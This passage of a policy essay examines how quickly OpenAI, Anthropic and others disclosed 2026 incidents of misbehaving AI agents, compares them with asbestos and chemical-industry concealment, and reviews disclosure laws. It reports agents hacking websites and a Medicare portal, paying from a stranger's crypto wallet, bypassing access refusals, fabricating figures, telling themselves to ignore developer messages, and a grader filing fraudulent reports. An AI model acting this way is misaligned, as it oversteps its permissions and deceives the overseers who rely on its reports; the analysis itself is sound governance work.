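The starting date of June 26 has an innocent explanation, although it looks suspicious. Agents first gained administrator access to OpenAI's software library that day, so it was a natural place to start investigating the break-in. The investigators were there to study Hugging Face, so leaving out the wiki is weak evidence that anyone meant to hide it.

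On balance, the wiki case meets the standard for concealment. OpenAI's statement and the employees' accounts indicate that it knew about the wiki before September 4, and probably before it answered Congress. The evidence that it chose to withhold this is that it left the wiki out when members of Congress asked about such incidents. The timing is the weakest part of the case, because no dated document shows which leaders knew or when. If only a few engineers knew in June, leaders concealed it for less than the eleven weeks between the visits to the wiki and OpenAI's confirmation. Nothing suggests that OpenAI gave a false account of the wiki, as the U.S. Radium Corporation did of its factory.

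### Whether the silence mattered

Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face break-in would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. That is possible, but OpenAI's leaders needed to hear about the wiki more than the public did. By July 5 the company had its own evidence of agents working together and gaining unauthorized access, and it still restarted the hacking tests two days later. A public announcement in June might have forced senior people to pay attention, but a better system for passing warnings upward might have done the same.

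The silence did affect how outsiders understood the break-in. Many could blame the test, since OpenAI had told the agents to hack and had lowered their safeguards. The wiki agents had only been looking things up. Mowshowitz concedes that they showed no abilities beyond those already seen at Hugging Face, but thinks they prove that a harmless task can lead to the same behavior. OpenAI's technical report had already given some evidence of this, since the first agents to leave notes for one another were working on routine jobs such as completing a spreadsheet. The wiki case was much larger and took place on somebody else's website.

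Fortune (2026) reported that within days the researchers had found signs of agents on 12 more websites, some of them from before or after the period in their first report. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers who joined the search had counted at least 14, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds were small. Many had not been independently confirmed, and nobody had traced most of the sites to a company. OpenAI had then acknowledged only the German wiki. Whether it concealed activity on the other sites is undecided, because the agents there may have belonged to someone else.

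Blumenthal asked OpenAI when it had learned about the other sites. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

### The Medicare portal

On June 18 an OpenAI research model got into a restricted part of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on September 23 (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026)).

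The direct harm seems to have been small. *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model accessed only combined statistics and file names, not patient records. But *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the agent may also have affected three other government systems. Prime Minister Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how long the company had taken to tell Australia.

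Twelve weeks passed between the intrusion and the notice to Services Australia. How to judge OpenAI depends on when it found out, which is not yet settled. If it discovered the intrusion in old logs in August or September, as it did with several other June cases, most of the twelve weeks passed before it knew. If its staff noticed in June, it waited nearly three months to tell a foreign government about a break-in to that government's website.

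The Australian government was at least partly responsible for the last 13 days of the public's wait, since it already knew about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra too.

### Cases that OpenAI found months later

OpenAI published its first six reports under the new framework on September 16 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month later, its disclosure page listed 19 incidents, dating from January to October 6. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most of them happened in May or June and that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them.

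The four cases OpenAI added that week all dated from June, but it did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one of the four, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site refused it access. In another, a model looking up public data got into an organization's internal systems and changed them. OpenAI marked both as critical.

In a third case, on June 26, a model that needed money to complete a test found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it. Its written reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission, which would have clearly warned anyone who read them, but OpenAI discovered the payment only in September, more than two months later. OpenAI published the case between two and six weeks after that, which is a reasonable time for checking what had happened and preparing a report.

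So in three of the four cases, OpenAI didn't know about the problem for much of the delay. It is still open to blame, because it had the logs all along and failed to look at some of them. It has since extended its monitoring for misalignment to all the traffic from its evaluations and from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for doing well on tasks. Concealment would require OpenAI to have known about the problems and chosen to keep quiet, and nothing about these three cases suggests that it did.

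The fourth case is different. If OpenAI learned of it before August, at least ten weeks passed before it appeared on the disclosure page. The delay may have an ordinary explanation, since OpenAI had no such page until September and was working through a backlog. OpenAI might also have decided that the case, like the wiki, didn't need announcing. There is no evidence about who made that decision, so the case remains undecided.

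OpenAI cannot check every log by hand, so it uses other AI models to grade and monitor its agents, but these can fail too. The model that graded the hospital data task marked some of the agent's answers correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag how the agent had obtained the data. In the October 6 case, a grader itself misbehaved by trying to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found. A factory owner with a careless inspector might similarly believe in good faith that the plant was safe.

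### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models. It had announced three of them by the time members of Congress wrote to it on August 10. Its assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), explains that during hacking tests the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had given them access to the internet. In one case a model uploaded malicious software to a public repository.

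Anthropic judged that the models had ignored signs that they were attacking real systems. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done, but that doesn't show how promptly the company reported the attacks.

The company made all four cases public itself, so they don't meet the standard for concealment unless someone shows that it knew about them long before it disclosed them. Like OpenAI, Anthropic left some of Congress's questions unanswered. Casar complained that it had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their limits in the past year, or whom it had told (Rep. Greg Casar's office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026)). In OpenAI's case, the wiki came to light two days later and showed what an incomplete answer could leave out. Anthropic may have had more incidents to report, may have had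 none, or may not have counted them.

Meta and Google made similar admissions, confirming that their models had hacked other companies. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked one company during a test, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. The confirmations show that each developer knew by the day it confirmed, but not when it first knew, so how late each disclosure was remains undecided.

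When a government agency runs a test, the developer is not the only one with the logs, which makes it harder to keep quiet about problems. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. OpenAI says the review of the exercise identified 19 events (unrelated to the 19 cases on its own page). Two involved an OpenAI model and the other 17 involved another developer's.

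### How long OpenAI took

| Event | OpenAI learned | Outsiders told | Detection delay | Disclosure delay | Made public by | Concealment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early message board and internet access (from May 12) | Late May | August 26, in detail | About 2 weeks | 3 months | OpenAI | No |
| German wiki (May 24 to June 22) | Probably June 21–22 | September 5 (public) | 4 weeks | 11 weeks | Outside researchers and Reuters | Yes |
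| Medicare portal (June 18) | Unclear | September 10 (government) | Unclear | Unclear; 12 weeks for both delays together | Australia's prime minister | Undecided |
| Payment from a cryptocurrency wallet (June 26) | September | Mid-October | 10 to 14 weeks | 2 to 6 weeks | OpenAI | No |
| Two other June cases | August or September | Mid-October | 1 to 4 months | 2 to 11 weeks | OpenAI | No |
| Remaining June case | Apparently before August | Mid-October | Under 2 months | At least 10 weeks | OpenAI | Undecided |
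| Hugging Face break-in (July 11–13) | July 20 | July 20 (Hugging Face), July 21 (public) | 9 days | 1 day | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | No |

Johns-Manville found scarring on its workers' X-rays and kept it from them for decades. OpenAI's delays were far shorter, and in several of the June cases most of the delay probably came before the company noticed the harm.

However, most of the dates on which OpenAI learned of an event come from OpenAI. A company that wants to look honest has a reason to give a late date, because the time before that date counts as a delay in detection rather than disclosure. There is no sign that OpenAI has falsified any of these dates, but outsiders can rarely check them. The wiki case is the exception, because the wiki's public logs recorded visits from OpenAI's addresses in June. That case also has the strongest evidence of concealment.

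## Which of these incentives AI developers share

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the break-in within a day of tracing it. Six weeks later, it left the German wiki out of its answer to Congress. Goodrich was just as inconsistent, hiding one disease and reporting another. Asking whether AI companies are honest is therefore less useful than asking what a developer loses by disclosing a hazard, what it loses if someone finds out later, and how likely that is.

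In 2025 Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, sorted the ways that firms impede knowledge of risks into four types, drawing on the history of tobacco, drugs and chemicals. The older cases described above include an example of each:

- Information generation means influencing what research people do and how. DuPont's executives did this when they put off a study of C8 until "after we are sued".
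- Information visibility means controlling who sees the findings, as the asbestos companies did through their contract with the Saranac Laboratory.
- Perceived credibility means shaping how far people trust the evidence. Emery Hayhurst vouched for leaded gasoline in an unsigned editorial while Ethyl was paying him.
- Information acknowledgment means avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk. The vinyl chloride makers' trade association accepted a report on the bone disease only in a version that called the cause "unknown".

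Ezell and Bucknall write that AI developers "may have incentives" to prevent, hide or distort information about risks, which includes failing to investigate as well as concealment. The companies also have the means to influence outside research. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, where 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them. That figure doesn't establish that the money changed anyone's findings.

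### What a developer loses by telling

Bad news from an AI company's laboratory can drive away customers, because the company sells the same kind of system that misbehaved. In 1924, Ethyl's owners could argue that gasoline contained only a thousandth part of what had killed the men at Bayway. AI developers can make a similar argument when they have turned off safeguards for a test or used a model they don't plan to release. But the tested model may also be on sale. Freedman and Hadfield point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was already public.

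Disclosing a hazard can also delay a release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that many developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to taking precautions once a model passes a certain threshold. A company that admits its model has passed the threshold then has to take those precautions. OpenAI accepted a similar setback in July, when it paused its use of an internal model and described the model's faults.

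AI developers share the oldest incentive to hide hazards, which is the fear of losing customers. It is unclear how strong this incentive is, because there is little evidence on how many customers leave after an incident.

### Lawsuits and the reasons not to look

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that, without strong regulation, AI development is governed largely by the law that lets injured people sue. He defends negligence suits but warns that the threat of such suits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He finds this "especially disturbing" because society relies on developers to discover those risks.

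The California report, which the state's governor requested, is more hopeful about lawsuits. It describes how tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while publicly stressing doubt. Their 1998 settlement with 52 states and territories required them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that opacity leads to costly litigation, and that AI companies with good safety practices could reduce their exposure to lawsuits by publishing those practices and letting outsiders verify them.

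Ramakrishnan and the California report can both be right, but about different companies. A developer can benefit from disclosing its record if it expects the record to look good, or from not investigating if it expects the record to look bad.

AI developers have less protection from victims than an American factory owner has from workers. Exclusive remedy doesn't cover Hugging Face or an Australian government agency, so either could sue and obtain internal documents through legal discovery. But the German volunteers mostly lost time, which courts may not compensate. Ramakrishnan thinks judges should widen the duty of care so that people can recover for economic or emotional harm when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. Fear of lawsuits is therefore probably a weak influence in either direction for incidents like those of 2026, though it would become much stronger if an agent badly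 injured someone.

Developers also have an incentive that asbestos makers lacked, because investigating a hazard can improve their product. Knowing more about workers' lungs didn't help anyone make better brake linings, but an agent that cheats at its tasks is a worse product, and a developer can improve it by finding out why it cheats. According to Freedman and Hadfield, Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI's July announcement and found that its models had broken into three companies months earlier. Nobody had detected the break-ins when they happened. Anthropic might never have searched without its competitor's disclosure, so one company's openness can help another find its own incidents sooner.

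Ezell and Bucknall list seven groups of remedies. One would limit confidentiality protections, which would make findings harder to hide. Another would instead allow more secrecy by expanding legal privileges, which keep some documents out of court and so make companies less afraid to write them.

### Who could find out

John Creech discovered the bone disease at Goodrich because a man complained of tender fingers. In most of the 2026 incidents, the agents harmed computer systems rather than people, and the systems often belonged to someone else. This can make the harm more likely to become public, since an outside victim has its own records and owes the developer no loyalty. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days. But while a man with scarred lungs eventually notices that he has trouble breathing, a company may never notice that an agent has copied its files.

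The developer's logs record what an agent did at each step, which makes them better evidence than an X-ray that two doctors may read differently. But the developer has complete control over them. In August, Freedman and Hadfield wrote that the public knew about the hacking failures only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. That was true of Anthropic's three cases, but Hugging Face had announced the breach itself, and within weeks two researchers had traced the German wiki from public pages. Their point applies even more to events inside a developer's own systems, such as the message board in OpenAI's software library, which left nothing for an outsider to find.

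Employees can reveal such events. OpenAI staff spoke to Reuters and Time in 2026. A good AI engineer can usually find another well-paid job, whereas a DuPont worker in West Virginia feared losing the paycheck that supported his family. Whistleblower laws also protect some who speak. But AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, so an employee who damages the company's reputation may lose money. The employees also weren't the ones who got hurt, so they have less personal reason to complain than the Bethlehem bricklayers did.

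The short time between cause and effect also makes hazards harder to hide. Selikoff needed decades of union records to connect asbestos with cancer. The researchers who found the wiki could match posts to their likely source within about three months.

### How long a silence has to last

DuPont's executives could expect to retire before anyone discovered what C8 had done. AI executives can't count on that, because the harm appears almost immediately. But they may need to stay silent for only a few weeks to get a product released or a bill defeated.

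The faster the technology improves, the more a developer gains from a short delay in disclosing a hazard. The evaluation group METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, argues that once models help to build their successors, oversight has to happen before the next generation arrives. By the time the public learns of a fault in one model, the company may already be using another that it built with the first one's help. This gives developers a motive to delay disclosure briefly, but there is no evidence that any of them has done so for this reason.

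A company has a reason to avoid bad news just before it sells shares. In early November 2026, Anthropic was planning to go public later that month, in what could be the biggest stock offering ever (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). US securities law discourages companies from hiding bad news by letting investors sue over a prospectus that misstates or leaves out important facts. But because the law protects investors rather than victims, it probably wouldn't reach an incident too small to affect the share price. Anthropic did let METR publish its assessment shortly before the planned sale, though investors may have taken "twice as fast" as good news.

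### Do developers hoard safety research?

Competition can give a company a reason to keep quiet about solutions as well as problems. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in a research training program, uses the term "safety hoarding" for holding back important safety research for commercial gain. A company might want customers to see it as the only safe supplier, or want a head start if governments tighten the rules. It might also have found a fix that is too expensive to use, and fear criticism for not using it.

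The evidence that AI developers hoard research is thin. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. But Leo Gao, who was still at OpenAI, said the company published most of its research on that subject. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and had become wary of papers that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors'. Two Anthropic researchers said they were fairly free to publish.

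These are the impressions of a few people, several of them anonymous. The essay's author thinks that duller explanations, such as the work of writing a paper, probably account for most of what stays unpublished. The clearest evidence comes from another industry, self-driving cars. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people who worked on them and found that they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive edge, which was one reason their companies didn't share crash data.

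Hoarding a safety technique also differs from hiding a harm, because the people exposed to a dangerous agent need to know about the danger, while only another developer can use a new training method. Regulation can change the incentive to hoard. The PVC maker that developed a closed process licensed it to its competitors at a profit after the new exposure limit gave them a reason to buy it.

### Good reasons and pretexts

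A developer can have good reasons to leave details out of an incident report. Attackers may copy an agent's method if the report describes it, and naming a victim whose systems are still vulnerable may invite more break-ins. Both reasons usually stop applying once someone fixes the flaw. Neither justifies keeping the break-in from the victim, so they could not excuse OpenAI for waiting to tell Services Australia about the Medicare intrusion, if OpenAI noticed the intrusion at the time.

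The concern that a report will help rivals lasts longer, and Anthropic cited it when METR assessed the company. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR wrote that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which of them depended on hidden evidence.

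Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that omitting details would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but said the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up. Brinsa notes that METR recorded this reason without endorsing it and warned that readers would have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason is believable, because evidence of how AI speeds up research may also show a competitor how to do the same. Johns-Manville could not have given this reason for hiding its workers' X-rays, which would not have helped a rival make insulation. But the reason would also make a good pretext, because the pages a regulator most needs may be the ones most useful to a competitor.

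Outsiders can check whether a developer's stated reason for withholding information explains what it left out. In August, Anthropic issued a risk report in public and private versions. In the public version, it said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". A rival would learn almost nothing from that sentence, so protecting trade secrets is a poor explanation for leaving it out.

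The omission may still have been innocent. Anthropic's central estimate in the private report was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and readers of the public version were less able to see how close a call this was.

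When a developer withholds technical evidence, outsiders need someone they trust to read it and judge the reasons for withholding it. METR (2025) did this for an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risks, and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. The terms of later reviews varied. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing.

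METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, but it depends on companies for access and receives free use of their models. It can't force a company to show it anything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, passes on a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Having officials read the report confidentially would address the worry about rivals, as long as they could keep its contents secret and understand them.

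### Is history a misleading guide?

There is a good case that the old scandals are the wrong comparison. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives, and note that many have called for transparency. No one is known to have died in the agents' break-ins. A developer can retrain an agent or restrict what it can reach, while nobody could make asbestos dust harmless. Several of the other differences also make hiding harder:

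| | Older producers | AI developers | Effect on hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Company files and medical records | Company logs | Easy in both cases |
| First victims | Mostly workers | Often other organizations' systems | Harder if the victim notices, easier if not |
| Time before harm appears | Days to decades | Often seconds | Harder for AI developers |
| Useful length of a silence | Often years | Possibly weeks | Easier for AI developers |
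| Staff who speak out | Often had few other employers nearby | Can usually find other work | Harder for AI developers |
| Victims' legal claims | Capped for American workers | Uncapped, but small so far | Little difference yet |
| Public attitude to danger | Denied it or played it down | Some publicize it | Unclear |

The last row is the most striking. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry to "slow the pace" at which it improves its models, whereas no asbestos executive ever asked competitors to mine less. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) offers the cynical explanation that AI executives talk about future catastrophe to distract politicians from present harms and to portray themselves as the only people who can control the technology. He points out that executives who called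 for a moratorium in March 2023 didn't observe it themselves. Hiscott describes a similar interpretation. Neither writer can establish what the executives believe, and some executives may simply be worried.

Whatever the motive, warning about AI in general is different from reporting a specific incident involving one's own agent. In the case of the German wiki, OpenAI had given general warnings but did not report what its agent did. General warnings may still help a little, because people who know that a company tests for danger have more reason to be suspicious when it reports none.

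Goodrich's managers could keep quiet about damage to a few men's fingertips without being people of bad character, because the harm was awkward to admit and outsiders were unlikely to discover it. AI developers will sometimes be in the same position, so the comparison holds even if their executives don't resemble tobacco executives. The old cases don't show how often AI developers will hide harms.

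Tobacco may be the least helpful precedent. By the 1950s, independent scientists had published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, so the companies had to spread doubt about that evidence. A developer whose agent misbehaves inside its own systems has no published evidence to dispute and can stay silent. The lack of a similar campaign by AI developers is therefore weak evidence that they are reporting everything they find.

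## Rules that force disclosure, and what they catch

When an AI agent misbehaves inside its developer's own systems, the developer can often keep quiet because nobody else has the logs. Chemical makers and employers once had the same advantage, and since the 1970s American lawmakers have tried several ways to take it away. Those rules can be judged on a long record, which the AI laws of 2025 and 2026 don't have yet.

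### What the older duties achieved

Since 1977, section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act has required companies to report evidence that one of their chemicals poses a substantial risk. They must tell the Environmental Protection Agency "immediately", which the agency now reads as within 30 days. A study of rats can be enough evidence, even if no person has fallen ill.

The terms of EPA's 1991 offer of reduced penalties help explain why it brought in 11,000 reports. A company that searched its files would pay $6,000 for each late animal study and $15,000 for each late study of people, up to a limit of $1 million. A company with 167 late animal studies would reach that limit and could submit any others for free. Companies probably sent some studies to be safe, but the response suggests that thousands of findings had stayed in company files despite the law. Even then, DuPont didn't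 report its 1981 finding of C8 in umbilical cord blood, which EPA got only after the Tennants' lawsuit.

OSHA's 1980 rule on records gives an employer 15 working days to show a worker who asks his exposure and medical records. But the rule doesn't make employers measure the air or examine anyone, so a company may have no records to show. Separate standards for some substances, including asbestos and vinyl chloride, do require monitoring.

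American employers must also log injuries, but many never get into the logs. In 2006 Kenneth Rosenman of Michigan State University and his colleagues compared several sets of Michigan records and estimated that the official national survey, which relies on employers' logs, missed about two-thirds of the state's work-related injuries and illnesses. The people who had to report an injury often had reasons not to, as at the plants where workers feared discipline or wanted a bonus for a clean record.

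Courts gave employers another reason to tell workers the truth. Exclusive remedy barred Reba Rudkin, a Johns-Manville worker, from suing over his original disease, but in 1980 California's supreme court let him sue over the worsening that he blamed on the company's silence. The state's legislature later wrote this exception into law. It is narrow because the worker has to prove that the employer knew about his illness and its connection to the job, so an employer that never examined its workers would be hard to sue this way.

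In aviation, people who filed reports got something in return. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a confidential system for reporting near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so since 1976 NASA has collected the reports and removed the names. A pilot who reports within ten days can normally avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional and involved no crime or accident. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. The reports can't show how common a mistake is, since people choose whether to file them, but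 they reveal mistakes that no inspector would have seen.

### What California requires

California's SB 53 has applied to AI developers since January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers must report "critical safety incidents". DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition, which covers four kinds of event:

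- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is injured.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce such behavior, and if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

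A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

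The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute's text in the legal database Counsel Stack. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also submit reports, though the office doesn't have to review them.

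The public can't obtain any of these reports through a records request, but the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary that names no one and leaves out trade secrets. The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Few companies train models this large, so the office may struggle to say anything specific without revealing which company it means.

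Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This part of the law deals most directly with what happens in-house. But an assessment of catastrophic risk can leave out things that have already gone wrong. A developer could honestly rate the risk as low without mentioning that its agents had taken over a wiki.

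An earlier version of the bill was much stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis, lists the changes legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to cases that result in harm, and made the internal-use assessments confidential. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

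SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates on what it has done in response.

The protection applies when employees tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over them or the problem. It doesn't cover talking to journalists, so SB 53 would not have protected the OpenAI employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki. It also leaves out contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill, and staff in unrelated jobs. An engineer who finds a strange message in a log may therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law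 protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, so it is little help if the company could legally keep the misbehavior quiet.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version adopted some of California's key definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must contain the same four pieces of information as California's, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher.

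A short deadline doesn't help much if the developer can decide when it starts. Under Governor Kathy Hochul's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer has "made or reached the determination" that an incident occurred. On that reading, a company that is still investigating isn't late. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July 5 alert without seeing the significance of the agents' messages would not have made that determination.

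The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which the bill's sponsor filed in May, starts the 72-hour reporting period earlier, when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If an engineer received those facts by email in June, a regulator could argue that the period began then, whatever the company's leaders concluded in August. The amendment covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law.

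Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, making his state the first to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't begin until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Under the May amendment, a developer would choose and pay its own auditor. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment could not depend on the findings. The auditor would see any material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer could insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The developer would have to publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

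It is less clear whether an auditor would check for unreported incidents. The amendment has the auditor test compliance with the section on safety frameworks, while the duty to report incidents is in a different section. The sections overlap, because a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the company must follow it. An auditor could reasonably ask for logs to test whether it does, though a cautious one might just check that a procedure exists.

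### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines according to severity:

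| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

OpenAI has signed the code. Constantin explains that the deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident, and that the reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public.

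Lawyers disagree about whether any of this applies to a model in training. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the agents' break-ins during tests. But the exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". A stranger's website is part of the real world, though the phrase seems meant for planned trials of a product, and OpenAI hadn't planned for its agents to post there. The code also tells companies to track serious incidents over a model's entire life, which is hard to reconcile with exempting everything before its release.

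### Federal law in the United States

No federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behavior. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes the more general laws that sometimes apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about its products' safety, which might include hiding a known weakness.

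These laws protect investors, people whose data leaks, and customers. An agent that misbehaves in a test may affect none of them.

One bill in Congress would make developers report warning signs, such as a model trying to escape human oversight. Senators are also considering a "duty of care", which would require companies to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. If Congress passed a reporting law at least as strict as California's, the state could accept compliance with that law in place of the reports it requires.

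### OpenAI's voluntary framework

On September 16, 2026, eleven days after it confirmed the wiki incident, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Under the framework, an incident can be reported even if no one was hurt. The six reports published with it included cases in which one model made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones, and another added instructions to its own notes, some of them telling it to ignore messages from its developer.

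Any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it, according to Fried and Sabin. Cases that are ready to disclose go public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations have no fixed deadline. OpenAI may publish an early notice, but legal or security obligations can delay the details. An employee who thinks a case should be disclosed and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

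OpenAI says it will favor disclosure even when it isn't sure an incident matters. This goes further than any of the state laws require. In *“Not solved”* (2026), Constantin quotes the company's argument that decisions about AI should rest on evidence outsiders "can examine for themselves".

The framework doesn't quite give outsiders that. They can read OpenAI's reports, but they can't inspect the logs or see which cases the reviewers turned down. The slow track will generally be for complex cases involving third parties, who may most need a prompt warning. The employees who spoke to Reuters said executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the wiki, so an appeal to senior leadership might not have helped them. OpenAI can also change or drop the framework at any time.

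### The German wiki, rule by rule

It is unclear when OpenAI learned that its agents were posting on the German wiki. If it learned on June 22, 2026, the second day of visits from OpenAI's addresses, California's 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on July 7, assuming the company had to report at all.

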